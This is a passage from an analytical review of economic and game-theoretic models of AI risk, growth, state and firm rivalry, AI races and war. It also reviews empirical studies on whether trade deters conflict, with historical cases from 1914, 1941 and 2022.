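Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate the curve with γ at 1.5, growth of 2% a year and a present risk of about 0.1% a year. In this simulation, humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving in the long run. A sudden ten-year jump in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, which is small compared with the risks people discuss for AI. By the same arithmetic, a restriction that removed one percentage point of AI risk would improve the chance of survival about as much as the ten-year jump.

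The argument also concerns technology in general, while a safety restriction on AI holds back only one kind of technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say they are not arguing against regulating risky technologies. In their model, growth lowers risk partly because it leads to severe regulation sooner. They support safety measures now if these are well targeted and do little harm to progress elsewhere.

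Whether moving faster reduces the risk depends on where the danger comes from. If a technology is dangerous as long as it exists, moving on from it quickly can help. If the danger comes from inventing it, as in Jones's model of AI, moving faster does not lower the total risk unless policy responds, and stopping is safest. AI probably carries both kinds of danger.

In the online discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a commenter with advanced AI in mind suggested that the argument breaks down if the peak of the curve is high enough. A society that does not survive the peak never benefits from the wealth that would follow. The commenter also noted that people worried about AI mostly want a larger share of resources to go to safety at the same rate of growth. In a later version of the argument by Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), the growth rate that minimises risk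 is typically above zero and may be high. Consumption and survival do not conflict below that rate, but the conflict remains for a government whose economy is already growing faster.

### Adopting AI gradually

A government can also adopt AI in some industries before others and learn from the results. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models this choice for a new technology that raises growth but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If a disaster comes, some of the industries that have adopted the technology cannot stop using it. Each year without a disaster makes the government more confident that none is coming, so it extends the technology to more industries.

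In their numerical example, there is initially a 20% chance that a disaster is coming. If one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average, does damage worth one to five times an industry's output, and leaves half of the adopting industries unable to switch back. By their formula, 20 years without a disaster would lower the chance that one is coming to about 8%, and 40 years would lower it to about 3%. The best policy takes about 40 years to reach full adoption if the technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%.

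Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons why a better technology should spread more slowly. First, they assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, so faster growth also makes the possible harm grow faster. Second, when the technology's benefits keep growing quickly for a long time, a short delay loses little of their total value. Their government has no special dislike of risk, so its caution does not depend on γ and comes instead from the chance of being unable to reverse adoption.

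The result holds only when the possible damage is larger than the benefit. If the damage is smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner. The model also requires growth to stay below the rate at which people discount the future (4% a year in the example), so it cannot handle explosive growth. And it assumes society learns about the danger at the same pace however little it uses the technology. If people mostly discover the harms of AI by using it, they learn less by waiting, and some early experiments would be worthwhile.

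In this model, private companies adopt the technology too early because they pay for only part of the damage they might cause. A tax equal to the rest of that damage would correct this. If the government cannot tailor the tax to each industry, it can still help by banning the technology in the industries where it could do the most harm until the danger looks small. This familiar kind of safety restriction leaves most of the economy free to grow.

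### From an ideal government to real politicians

None of these models includes a hostile state, though Gan includes a rival, only as a fixed limit on how long the leading country can wait. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a discussion of an early draft of Aschenbrenner's work, argued in 2019 that fear of being conquered can drive a country to build dangerous technology no matter how rich it is.

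The models also describe what a government should do, and there is good reason to doubt that real governments would do it, even without a rival. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, with no special concern for the distant future, already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. American agencies routinely use the $10 million figure when they write safety rules. If they also applied it to catastrophic risks, the shortfall in spending that Shulman and Thornley describe would not exist.

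Short terms of office are one likely cause, though they do not always favour growth. Suppose a leader counts only the next four years, AI would raise growth from 2% to 10%, and γ is 2. By the formula used above, she should accept a risk of only about 2% if the catastrophe would come at once, because most of the gains arrive after she has left. If the catastrophe would come in year five, she should accept any risk. Growiec and Prettner likewise find that impatience can favour either growth or caution. Such a leader's choice depends on whether the growth or the danger arrives first, and AI investment is already raising growth.

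Lobbying pushes more consistently against restrictions. A safety rule imposes costs on a few companies that know exactly what they stand to lose, while everyone gets a slightly smaller chance of disaster. The companies that adopt too early in Acemoglu and Lensman's model would also have reason to fight the tax meant to slow them down. The models assume that every citizen gets the same rise in income. If most of the gains went to the owners of AI companies instead, the average voter would have less reason to accept the risk, while those owners would have the most to gain and the most money to spend on persuading the government to accept it.

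## Models of rival states that fear falling behind

The single government in Jones's model receives all the gains from the risk it takes and suffers all the losses. If there are two states, part of the danger that one creates falls on the other, and a state that restricts AI alone may lose ground to its rival. Both effects can lead governments to accept more risk than they would if they decided jointly.

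### Two states and one restriction

Suppose two equally strong states both restrict AI. A state that drops its restrictions gains growth worth g. If it is the only one to do so, it also takes an advantage worth r from its rival. Each state that drops its restrictions exposes both states to an expected loss of L, because an AI catastrophe would probably cross borders. All three are in the same units, such as percentages of a year's income. The table shows the result for one state, compared with both restricting AI.

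| | Rival restricts | Rival drops its restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| State restricts | 0 | −r − L |
| State drops its restrictions | g + r − L | g − 2L |

A state that drops its restrictions changes its own result by g + r − L whatever its rival does, so it gains by dropping them whenever g + r is greater than L. But if g is less than 2L, both states would be better off if both restricted AI than if neither did.

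| g | r | L | What each state does | Result for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 5 | restricts | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | drops its restrictions | −6 |
| 6 | 0 | 5 | drops its restrictions | −4 |
| 12 | 0 | 5 | drops its restrictions | +2 |

When g is 4, growth alone isn't worth the danger, and both states keep their restrictions if r is 0. If r is 3, both drop their restrictions and lose 6, because either would lose 8 if it alone kept them. If r were greater than L, rivalry would lead both states to drop their restrictions even if neither government cared about growth.

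When g is 6, restriction fails even without rivalry, because each state ignores the damage it does to the other. When g is 12, growth is worth the danger even for the two states together, so they have no reason to agree on a restriction.

This weakens one of the earlier tests of motive. A government that accepts a restriction only if its rival joins may fear that rival, but a government with g at 6 and r at 0 would do the same.

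If the states face the same choice every year, each can threaten to drop its restrictions permanently once the other does. With g at 4, r at 3 and L at 5, a state that breaks the agreement gains 2 in the first year and loses 6 in every later year. The agreement survives if leaders value a payoff next year at more than a quarter of the same payoff this year.

A threat to retaliate doesn't deter cheating if the cheated state can no longer carry it out. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon describes two gunslingers who would each like to shoot the other in the back. They cannot keep the peace by threatening to retaliate, because the victim would be dead. A race for a permanent military lead has the same problem, since the losing state could be left unable to retaliate.

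### Cutting corners to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins the race. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e measures the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

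Suppose nobody knows how skilled any team is. If a team lowers its safety, s, by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway in one case out of n, and in those cases lowering safety raises the chance of disaster by ε. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

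The next table shows results from the paper's formulas with μ set to 1, which means the largest possible difference in skill matters as much as giving up all precautions.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Only its own skill | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
| Everyone's skill | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

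Lower enmity reduces the danger in every row. Extra teams increase it, except when teams know only their own skill and μ is large enough. Extra teams then make the race safer, because the winner is more likely to be a skilled team that doesn't need to cut corners. The danger also falls when skill matters more, because a team gains less by cutting corners.

This model leaves out any growth lost to delay. A team with zero enmity benefits from the AI whoever builds it, so it has no reason to hurry. The model can therefore show how rivalry leads to recklessness, but not that rivalry matters more than growth. Nobody has measured the enmity between the United States and China on the model's scale.

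### When the state that is behind gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models both when states deploy a technology and how carefully they do it. Two states gain knowledge at random over time. In each period, a state can wait or deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build. If it knows enough, it can also deploy a weaker version it understands better. A more powerful version is more likely to win the race and more likely to cause a disaster for both states. A state that waits long enough will master the technology and can then use it safely. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and each state loses 1 in a disaster. Since e is always below 1, a disaster is worse than losing the race.

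In a simplified calculation with these payoffs, let w be a state's chance of winning if it waits, and P the chance that deploying now ends the race, in victory or disaster. If its rival is waiting, the state gains by deploying as long as the chance of disaster is below P × e × (1 − w).

Suppose enmity is 0.6 and deploying now has a 50% chance of ending the race. A state that is level with its rival, and so has an even chance of winning if it waits, would accept up to a 15% chance of disaster. A state with only a 10% chance of winning if it waits would accept up to 27%, but no more than about 5% if its technology is so poor that deploying has only a 10% chance of ending the race.

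A close race can therefore be safer than one with a leader and a follower. Stafford and colleagues find that this happens when enmity is high and the follower's technology is good enough to give it a real chance. When enmity is moderate or the follower's technology is poor, the follower waits, and the danger rises if it catches up. Higher enmity never reduces the risk in their model.

This matters for denial measures such as export controls because, if enmity is high, keeping a rival slightly behind could be more dangerous than letting it catch up or leaving it hopelessly far behind. The paper nevertheless warns outsiders against trying to adjust the gap, and suggests that reducing enmity may be more effective.

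Safety research can also backfire. In one example with enmity at 0.3, the states avoid using the most powerful version they can build if each attempt carries more than about a 20% chance of disaster. Below about 17%, they use it at every stage of the race. Cutting the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make an eventual disaster more likely. At high enmity, the states are more likely to be using that version already, so making it safer usually helps.

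### Whether shared danger restrains anyone

In the two-state example, a state that restricts AI removes its own share of the danger. But if one catastrophe would harm everyone and someone will build the AI anyway, restricting AI may not reduce the danger at all. A state would then build AI whenever g + r is above zero, however large the danger. Tan's *The Suicide Region* uses this kind of reasoning to explain why the United States and China are accelerating investment although they acknowledge that AI could cause a global catastrophe. *Competitively Irresponsible* (2025) likewise argues that recklessness is hard to avoid when a dangerous technology gives its owner a strong competitive advantage.

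This conclusion holds only if one state's restraint has almost no effect on the total risk. That assumption is too pessimistic if each extra project adds its own chance of an accident, or if the leader would take more time once its rival slowed down.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study this problem among firms seeking artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total resources among more firms moves resources from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Above a certain number of firms, they all keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explains that a firm that dropped out would still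 suffer from a catastrophe, so it may as well try to win.

This may explain why some AI executives ask for regulation while investing billions in the race. A rule that binds every firm lets each one spend more on safety without losing ground. A firm can also slow its rivals by committing to caution, if they believe it. Limits on computing power are less reliable because, when there are few competitors, extra resources can make AI safer by letting firms put more into safety as well as speed.

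These results carry over only partly to states. A government can impose a common rule on firms and fine those that break it, but nobody can do that to the United States and China. Nor can great powers merge, as firms can. A frightened government can also raise taxes and spend far more on the race, whereas in the model there is mostly a fixed total to divide. States may also fear losing their independence, which is worse than losing a market. But only two states are leading contenders, and in the model a race is safer with fewer competitors.

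### Why growth could lead to war

Even if AI never caused an accident, it could make one state much stronger than another. In theory, the two could always avoid fighting over this. Powell (2006) explains in *War as a Commitment Problem* that war destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so some peaceful division would leave both better off. But neither state can guarantee that it will keep to the division, which is known as the commitment problem.

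Suppose two states have an income of 100 a year to divide between them. War would permanently destroy a fifth of it, and the winner would take the rest. The stronger state has a 60% chance of winning today but would have only a 20% chance next year, after an AI boom in the other country.

If the declining state fights now, it can expect 60% of 80, or 48 a year. If it waits, the rising state could later expect 80% of 80, or 64 a year, from fighting. The rising state will therefore demand at least 64, which leaves the declining state with no more than 36 a year. Even if the rising state gave up all 100 this year, the declining state would gain more from war if its leaders looked at least six years ahead.

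Both states would do better with a permanent equal split than with war, since the declining state would get 50 instead of 48 and the rising state 50 instead of 32. But next year the rising state could threaten war and demand more, and no court could make it keep to the split. For very patient states, Powell finds that war follows if the change in the chance of winning, multiplied by the share of income that survives a war, is greater than the share destroyed. Here 0.4 × 0.8 is 0.32, which is greater than 0.2.

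Fearon stresses that the declining state attacks "because it fears the peace it will have to accept", and need not expect to be attacked itself. He argues that in the war over Kuwait, the United States feared the bargaining power Iraq would gain by controlling so much oil, not an Iraqi invasion of America.

More income for both countries does not necessarily make war less likely. Suppose AI doubles total income from the second year on, and the winner of a war would still get the extra income. War now would then give the declining state 48 in the first year and 96 a year after that, while peace would give it at most 100 in the first year and 72 a year after that. War becomes the better choice for leaders who look at least four years ahead, compared with six without the doubling, because the states are competing for a larger future income. In this example, shared growth prevents war only if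 war would end the growth, for instance by destroying the data centres and chip factories it depends on, or if somebody can guarantee how the states will divide the income.

Fast growth also leaves less time to adjust. If one of two equally large economies grows at 30% a year and the other at 2%, the first is about 3.4 times as large as the second after five years. At 5% and 2%, it is only 16% larger. In this respect, explosive growth in one country is a danger to the other, even if both get richer.

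By Powell's condition, no shift in power would justify a war that destroyed more than half of what was at stake, as an all-out nuclear war would. The danger between nuclear powers is more likely to come from an attack that its planners think they can keep limited, or from a crisis that gets out of control. Short terms in office may also help keep the peace, since a president who looks only four years ahead would accept the best peaceful offer in the original example.

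Powell describes another path to war, in which a state must spend so much each year on deterring its rival that a war to remove the threat seems cheaper. This can happen even if the balance of power does not change.

### Inspections

With reliable inspections, neither state could secretly drop its restrictions. Each government would then choose between joint restriction and a joint race, so it would compare g with 2L instead of g + r with L. In the example with g at 4, r at 3 and L at 5, both would choose restriction.

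Inspections also reveal how much progress each side has made. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowing this makes the race more dangerous. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that states compete less when they learn they are far apart, but may abandon safety to win when they learn they are close. Revealing progress is therefore riskiest when a small lead almost guarantees victory. Inspections would also become harder over time, because the falling training costs that Erdil and Besiroglu describe would let a state hide a dangerous project in a smaller facility.

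Better information doesn't solve the commitment problem either. The two states in the war example agree exactly on who is stronger now and who will be later. Powell points out that Britain grew more willing to fight Germany in 1939 as it became more certain of what Hitler wanted. Inspections can show that a state is keeping its promise this year, but not that it will keep it once it is much stronger.

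### Sharing the benefits

The leading state could offer the other a share of AI's benefits in return for staying out of the race. In the two-state example with g at 4 and L at 5, restriction would hold only if sharing reduced r from 3 to below 1.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) argues that cash payments from the leading state are unlikely to stop a rival from racing. A rival that received a single large payment could take the money and keep racing. If the payments were annual, the leader would stop them once it was too far ahead for the rival to catch up, and the rival would expect this from the start.

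They propose sharing technology instead, as nuclear powers share civilian nuclear technology with countries that promise not to build nuclear weapons. In their model, the leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one, and the follower does no research of its own. The gap between them stays the same, so the follower can still rejoin the race if the leader stops sharing. Sharing also reduces accidents, because the follower receives only technology the leader has already tested. The agreement can hold even if some cheating goes undetected.

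When the stakes are high and each new discovery is fairly profitable, the two sides cooperate only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. In one example, they cooperate if the leader is two discoveries ahead. If it is only one ahead, the follower prefers to race, and if it is three or more ahead, the leader stops sharing. As the profit from each discovery rises, the range of gaps that allows cooperation narrows and eventually disappears, so the growth motive makes the rivalry harder to settle.

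A more basic objection is that the model stops when the race ends. The follower accepts that its rival will be first to build "transformative AI", a breakthrough that changes the strategic situation. The model treats the harm from losing as a fixed amount, so the winner never gets the chance to demand more. A state that feared for its independence would want a guarantee for the period after the race. Shared technology may also have military uses, and Powell shows that a concession can itself cause war if it suddenly increases the other side's power, as giving up a strategic mountain pass might.

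The nuclear precedent is encouraging but not decisive. Stafford and Trager report that about 40 countries could develop nuclear weapons and only nine have done so. They acknowledge that protection by nuclear-armed allies contributed to this, and that critics blame civilian aid for spreading weapons technology. Most of the countries that gave up nuclear weapons were not great powers competing for first place.

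### Threats of sabotage

Each state could instead threaten to hack a rival's project or attack its data centres if the project seemed likely to give the rival a decisive lead. This would make racing alone less attractive. With g at 4, r at 3 and L at 5, restriction holds if there is more than a two-in-three chance that sabotage would remove the advantage.

The threat of sabotage could also start the war it was meant to prevent, a danger that Katzke and Futerman see in the race itself. An early attack is more tempting if sabotage destroys little, because Powell's condition is then easier to meet. The attacker has to know where the rival's most advanced systems are and recognise a dangerous one in time. If it expects the rival's AI to make later attacks impossible, it has reason to strike early, even on doubtful evidence. If the same data centres serve ordinary businesses, attacking them would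 reduce the economic growth that both countries wanted.

A joint restriction could make an attack less tempting by slowing the shift in power. Suppose the shift in the original war example took five years instead of one, and the rising state gave up all the income during that time. The declining state would then gain from war only if its leaders looked at least 27 years ahead. But the rising state would have to postpone its growth and future power, and trust that its rival was not using the delay to catch up.

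## Studies of prosperity and war

In the war models just described, leaders compare the income they would have in peace with what they would have after a war. Research on past conflicts shows how far real leaders have done the same. Most of it concerns trade, because war usually interrupts trade and governments have long recorded exports and imports.

Liberal and realist theorists disagree about whether trade makes war less likely. Liberals argue that trade makes war more expensive, since a country that attacks its customers loses their business. Realists, who think states put their own security first, argue that a country that relies on foreign goods is vulnerable and may fight to secure them. According to *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict*, a review essay in the journal International Security, considerable evidence supports both claims.

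### Trade and military disputes

Statistical studies usually take every pair of countries in every year and check whether pairs that trade more have fewer military disputes, which range from threats to full-scale wars. The political scientists John Oneal and Bruce Russett found in the 1990s that pairs that traded more did have fewer disputes. They first studied 1950 to 1985 and later extended their data back to the 1880s. Over the longer period, a pair whose trade was well above average (by one standard deviation) had roughly 40% less risk of a dispute in any given year. Katherine Barbieri, who studied 1870 to 1938, found instead that pairs with closer trade ties had more disputes.

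Part of the disagreement comes from measurement. Oneal and Russett compared trade with the size of each economy, while Barbieri compared it with each country's total trade. By her measure, a nearly closed economy that buys its few imports from one neighbour is highly dependent on that neighbour, even if losing the imports would do little harm. *Make Trade Not War?* (Martin, Mayer and Thoenig, 2008) also points out that Barbieri did not allow for distance. Neighbours trade more than distant countries and have more to quarrel about, so trade can appear to cause conflict when the real cause is a shared border.

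Reverse causation is harder to deal with. Countries that expect to fight each other may stop trading beforehand, in which case good relations are a cause of trade as well as a result of it. Gartzke (2017), in *Theoretical and Methodological Reflections on Economic Interdependence and War*, gives the example of the United States, which worked hard during the Cold War to keep Western merchants from trading with the Soviet Union.

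Martin and colleagues tried to avoid this problem with data for 1950 to 2000. They compared disputes with trade four years earlier and followed the same pairs of countries over time. They also used changes in trade that had little to do with a pair's own relations, such as the tariff cuts that European countries granted to poor ones.

They then separated trade between two countries from those countries' trade with everyone else. A military conflict cuts trade between the opponents by more than 35% in the same year, and it takes about 17 years to recover. Trade with other countries barely changes. A country with many trading partners therefore has less to lose by fighting any one of them. The table gives their estimates for countries less than 1,000 kilometres apart.

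| Level of trade | Chance of a military conflict in 2000 |
|---|---|
| Actual trade in 2000 | 4.46% |
| Trade between the two countries back at its 1970 level | 4.81% |
| Trade with all other countries back at its 1970 level | 3.41% |
| Both back at their 1970 levels | 3.67% |

By these estimates, the growth of trade between 1970 and 2000 made conflict between neighbours about a fifth more likely, because trade with other countries raised the risk more than trade between the two neighbours lowered it.

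The finding about trade with other countries held up in nearly all of Martin and colleagues' tests. The peaceful effect of trade between the two opponents was less robust, and it disappeared in two tests that followed the same pairs over time. They attribute this to poor trade records for countries in conflict. A later study, which the Cato Institute summarised in a research brief, contradicts the finding about trade with other countries. It concludes that openness to global trade strongly favours peace, especially between distant countries.

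The numbers in the table are of little use for judging the United States and China, because Martin and colleagues estimate that the effects become extremely small for countries more than 2,000 kilometres apart. Washington is over 11,000 kilometres from Beijing.

### Capital markets and growth rates

In a 2007 study covering 1950 to 1992, Gartzke looked at capital as well as trade. He found fewer disputes between countries that placed few restrictions on foreign investment and currency exchange. Once he took these restrictions into account, democracy no longer explained much of the peace between democracies.

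One proposed reason is that investors pull their money out when a leader threatens war. A leader who makes the threat anyway shows that he means it, so his opponent is less likely to misjudge him and end up at war. If this is right, a stock market that depends heavily on AI could make an American president's threats more credible as well as more expensive. The main weakness is again reverse causation, since governments that already feel safe may be more willing to open their markets. An index of legal restrictions also doesn't measure how much money investors stood to lose.

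Evidence on growth rates is thinner. Nazli Choucri and Robert North argued in 1975 that growing populations and industries had pushed the European powers to look abroad for resources and markets before 1914, which brought them into conflict. Joshua Goldstein found in 1988 that the deadliest great-power wars of the past five centuries tended to come late in long economic expansions, perhaps because governments could then afford them. The Second World War doesn't fit this pattern, as it followed a decade of depression. China doesn't fit easily either, as its economy grew by nearly 10% a year for three decades after 1979 and it fought no major war in that time.

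Martin and colleagues found that the income levels of two countries, and the gap between them, made no clear difference to their risk of conflict. This is only indirect evidence about growth, because a rich country may be growing slowly and a poor one quickly. No great power has ever grown at anything like 30% a year.

### What leaders expect from trade

In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), Dale Copeland, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, argues that dependence on trade favours peace when leaders expect the trade to continue, and war when they expect to lose it. His theory builds on the idea that leaders care about what they will have in ten years as well as what their country could lose today, which is what trade statistics record. *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, 2016) collects three reviews of the book and Copeland's reply.

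Copeland gives the example of a country that produces 100 on its own and 110 when it trades. Trade leads its industries to specialise, so if a partner cuts it off, output falls to 85. He counts the full drop from 110 to 85 as the country's dependence. If its leaders expect trade to continue, starting a war would put that 25 at risk. If they expect a cut-off, they think they will lose the 25 anyway, so fear of losing it no longer deters them, and seizing the supplies by force may look better than waiting.

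In this theory, current trade can be a poor guide to the risk of war. Copeland says Germany traded heavily from 1900 to 1914 but had good reason to think other powers would shut it out of future trade. Between 1972 and 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union traded little but hoped to trade much more, and their relations improved. Then a political struggle in Congress undermined Soviet hopes for trade, and relations worsened again.

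Patrick Shea, one of the reviewers, objects that a country can adapt after a cut-off and recover from 85 to 100. Copeland replies that the country's rivals might have reached 115 or 130 by then, so it would have fallen behind even if it recovered all its income. A government worried about its rank could object to a unilateral AI pause for the same reason, even if the pause only delayed its income.

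Copeland tested his theory on 40 periods of crisis, war or reconciliation among great powers between 1790 and 1991. He judges that economic interdependence played a moderate to strong part in 30 of them, according to a review in Responsible Statecraft. The next table shows the share of cases in which he thinks each theory explains at least part of what leaders did. The percentages overlap because two theories can each explain part of the same case.

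| Theory | All 40 periods | The 30 in which interdependence mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders act on the trade they expect (Copeland) | 65% | 87% |
| Dependence itself drives states to seize what they need | 28% | 37% |
| Trade restrains leaders by making war costly | 7% | 10% |

Benjamin Fordham, the most critical of the reviewers, doubts that anyone could study so many cases closely enough to support these figures. Copeland treats some wars at length and others in a few sentences. His book does not define a great power, and it includes China in the Opium War of 1839 but not in the Korean War. It also divides the Cold War into 11 periods while counting the wars of the French Revolution as one.

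Copeland answers that he had criteria for dividing the periods, and that he counted the Napoleonic Wars only once because they support his theory and he didn't want to inflate its score. He also notes that leaving out two wars between China and Japan, which other theories explain better, would help his theory. Its share would then rise from 65% to 68%.

A more damaging objection from Fordham is that the sample consists almost entirely of crises, wars and the years that led up to them. It leaves out long periods of calm, such as relations between Britain and the United States after their dispute over Venezuela in 1895 and 1896. If trade prevented many quarrels from becoming crises, the sample would omit most of those cases. Gartzke makes the same objection and adds that great powers are an unusual group, because trade helps make an economy large enough to support a great power.

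The 65% therefore measures how often pessimism about trade fits a crisis that did happen. It doesn't show how much pessimism raises the chance of war, which would require knowing how often equally pessimistic leaders kept the peace.

Copeland's cases also cannot show what leaders would do for income alone, because he assumes that leaders care only about their country's security and value trade for the power it brings. Fordham's own research on the First World War comes closer to answering that question. He found that the American regions whose exports grew most between 1913 and 1916 were more inclined to support President Woodrow Wilson's efforts to protect trade with Britain and France, even at the risk of war. Here the desire for growth made a country more willing to fight. Copeland, however, thinks Wilson himself moved toward war only in 1917, after Germany began unrestricted submarine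 warfare and proposed an alliance to Mexico.

### Germany in 1914

Before the First World War, the British journalist Norman Angell argued in *The Great Illusion* that conquest could no longer enrich a modern country, because its wealth depended on credit and trade that a war would destroy. He did not claim that war had become impossible, although people often remember the book that way.

The war ruined both winners and losers, much as he had warned. But in the summer of 1914, German leaders worried more about Russia's growth than their own. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the general staff, had told the foreign minister that spring that Russia would finish rearming in two or three years, and that Germany should fight before then. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, thought the future belonged to Russia, which "grows and grows", according to his assistant's diary. Russia's economic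 boom had created the commitment problem described earlier.

Historians still disagree about how much fear of decline explains the outbreak of war in 1914. Fritz Fischer held that Germany's leaders used the July crisis to bid for world power, while Christopher Clark spreads responsibility across several governments. Dale Copeland argues that German leaders chose war defensively because they feared decline, and he finds little sign that groups at home pushed them into it.

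Two other facts make the case a weaker test of Angell's argument. The crisis began between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, which had already fought a tariff war, so trade among the larger powers did little to prevent the initial dispute. German planners also hoped to defeat France in about six weeks, and the cost of a long war does not deter leaders who expect a short one.

### Japan in 1941

Japan bought most of its oil from the United States. In July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, President Franklin Roosevelt froze Japan's assets, which in practice ended the oil sales. Japan had roughly two years of oil in reserve. Its navy would weaken with every month of waiting, and Japan could seize oil in the Dutch East Indies.

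Japan's leaders attacked in December even though they thought ultimate victory was unlikely. Copeland says they knew their economy might recover from the embargo in absolute terms, but they feared that the United States and the Soviet Union, which had plenty of oil, would keep growing and overtake them in the region.

The main explanation among historians, by Copeland's own account, is that militarists took over the Japanese state after 1930 and drove it into an irrational war. Copeland finds that officials who wanted a deal with America prevailed through three rounds of talks in 1941, and that Japan turned decisively to war only in late November. Fordham replies that the range of opinion was already narrow by then, and that assassinations and other pressures had helped produce a leadership that would rather fight a war it expected to lose than give up Japan's place among the great powers.

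Shea doubts that the case fits Copeland's theory, because Japan attacked after the oil had stopped rather than when its leaders first feared losing it. He also notes that the embargo worked for a while, making Japan less aggressive towards the Soviet Union and bringing it back to the negotiating table.

In Copeland's view, Roosevelt kept the embargo because Japan would have used American oil to attack the Soviet Union, just when the Soviet army was needed against Hitler. If so, Roosevelt also put security above commerce, and he knew that the embargo might lead to war. Economic threats restrain a state only while it still has something to lose, and once Roosevelt had cut off the oil, Japan had much less to lose by fighting.

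### Russia and Europe in 2022

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the European Union was Russia's largest trading partner and the main buyer of its gas. Russia's leaders risked this trade to gain control of Ukraine. They probably expected a quick victory and a mild response, since Europe had kept buying Russian gas after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. Russia kept fighting even after Western governments froze about $300 billion of its foreign reserves and Gazprom, the state gas company, reported a large loss in 2023.

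Europe also had a lot to lose, since Russia supplied about 45% of the EU's gas imports in 2021. By 2023, that share had fallen to about 15%, but only partly because European governments chose to give up cheap gas for security. They banned Russian coal and most Russian oil, and in March 2022 they announced a plan to reduce their dependence on Russian gas. They did not ban pipeline gas, largely because Germany's government feared a deep recession, and Russia then cut most of the supply itself.

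Economists led by Rüdiger Bachmann estimated in March 2022 that a complete stop to Russian energy imports would cost Germany between 0.5% and 3% of GDP. Industry leaders expected much worse. Germany lost most of its Russian gas without a deep recession, partly because Norway and the United States sold Europe more. European governments set aside more than €500 billion to protect households and firms from high energy prices, according to the Brussels think tank Bruegel. Much of that was a transfer within Europe rather than a loss of output.

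The German government therefore overestimated how much a restriction would hurt, or at least treated the higher estimates as too dangerous to test. A government asked to restrict AI might do the same, because the companies that would bear the cost also know the most about it. Europe's later choices are stronger evidence of its priorities. It did not return to Russian gas after the emergency, and in December 2025 its institutions agreed to end the remaining imports by late 2027. By then it had other supplies, and giving up Russian gas cost much less.

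### Trade between enemies

Some states keep trading with countries they are fighting. Britain traded with its enemies in the First World War until 1 October 1918, less than six weeks before the armistice. India and Pakistan traded during their wars of 1947 and 1965, and Croatia and Yugoslavia did so in 1992. Mariya Grinberg, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studies these cases in her book *Trade in War* (2025).

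Her explanation concerns particular goods, not trade as a whole. MIT News' *Why countries trade with each other while fighting* reports that governments allow trade in a product if it won't help the enemy win the present war, or if ending the trade would damage their own economy in the long run. Nearly any product has some military use, but some take an enemy longer to turn into military strength. A country that expects a short war can safely sell its enemy products that take a long time to convert. *Hope despite Hostility* (Van Heuvelen, 2025), a review for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, summarizes the theory as a balance between what makes military sense and what the economy can bear.

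In 1917, for example, Germany decided to sell dyes to Britain even though they had military uses, such as coatings for equipment. German planners believed that their submarines would end the war within months, before the dyes could help Britain much. The submarines failed to do so, and Grinberg finds that governments seldom predict the length of their wars correctly.

Britain tightened its rules as the war went on. At first it restricted only 20% of the goods that it eventually kept from the enemy, according to a passage from Grinberg quoted in Inkstick's *The Company and the State, Part II*. *Wartime Commercial Policy and Trade between Enemies*, Grinberg's 2021 article on the British case, finds that the time needed for military conversion determined when Britain banned a product, and that domestic political pressure mattered only marginally.

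This is some of the clearest evidence of how governments rank income against security, since the same officials were deciding about both at the same time. They protected income where they thought it was safe, and gave it up as the military danger grew. A government that sells AI chips to a rival faces a similar question about how quickly the rival could put them to military use.

Grinberg concludes that even strong trade relations do not reliably deter war. If some trade survives the fighting, war also does less economic damage than liberal theorists assume. Her cases fit the estimate by Martin and colleagues that a conflict cuts trade between the opponents by about a third.

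### How much economic loss deters leaders

Lost trade is usually small beside the other costs of a war. Gartzke finds that since the Second World War, fewer than 4% of pairs of countries have traded enough for the loss of that trade to fundamentally change a decision about going to war. A leader willing to accept thousands of deaths will rarely be deterred by the loss of some exports. Gartzke suggests that trade may do more to prevent war at an earlier stage, by keeping countries from becoming rivals.

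The leaders of Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941 thought their countries would decline if they waited. Warnings about lost income do little to deter leaders who believe this, because they think peace could also bring losses. Economic ties are more likely to restrain leaders who expect peace to keep bringing economic gains. Copeland uses this argument to explain why trade between the United States and China grew after 1985 and why their relations were fairly cooperative.

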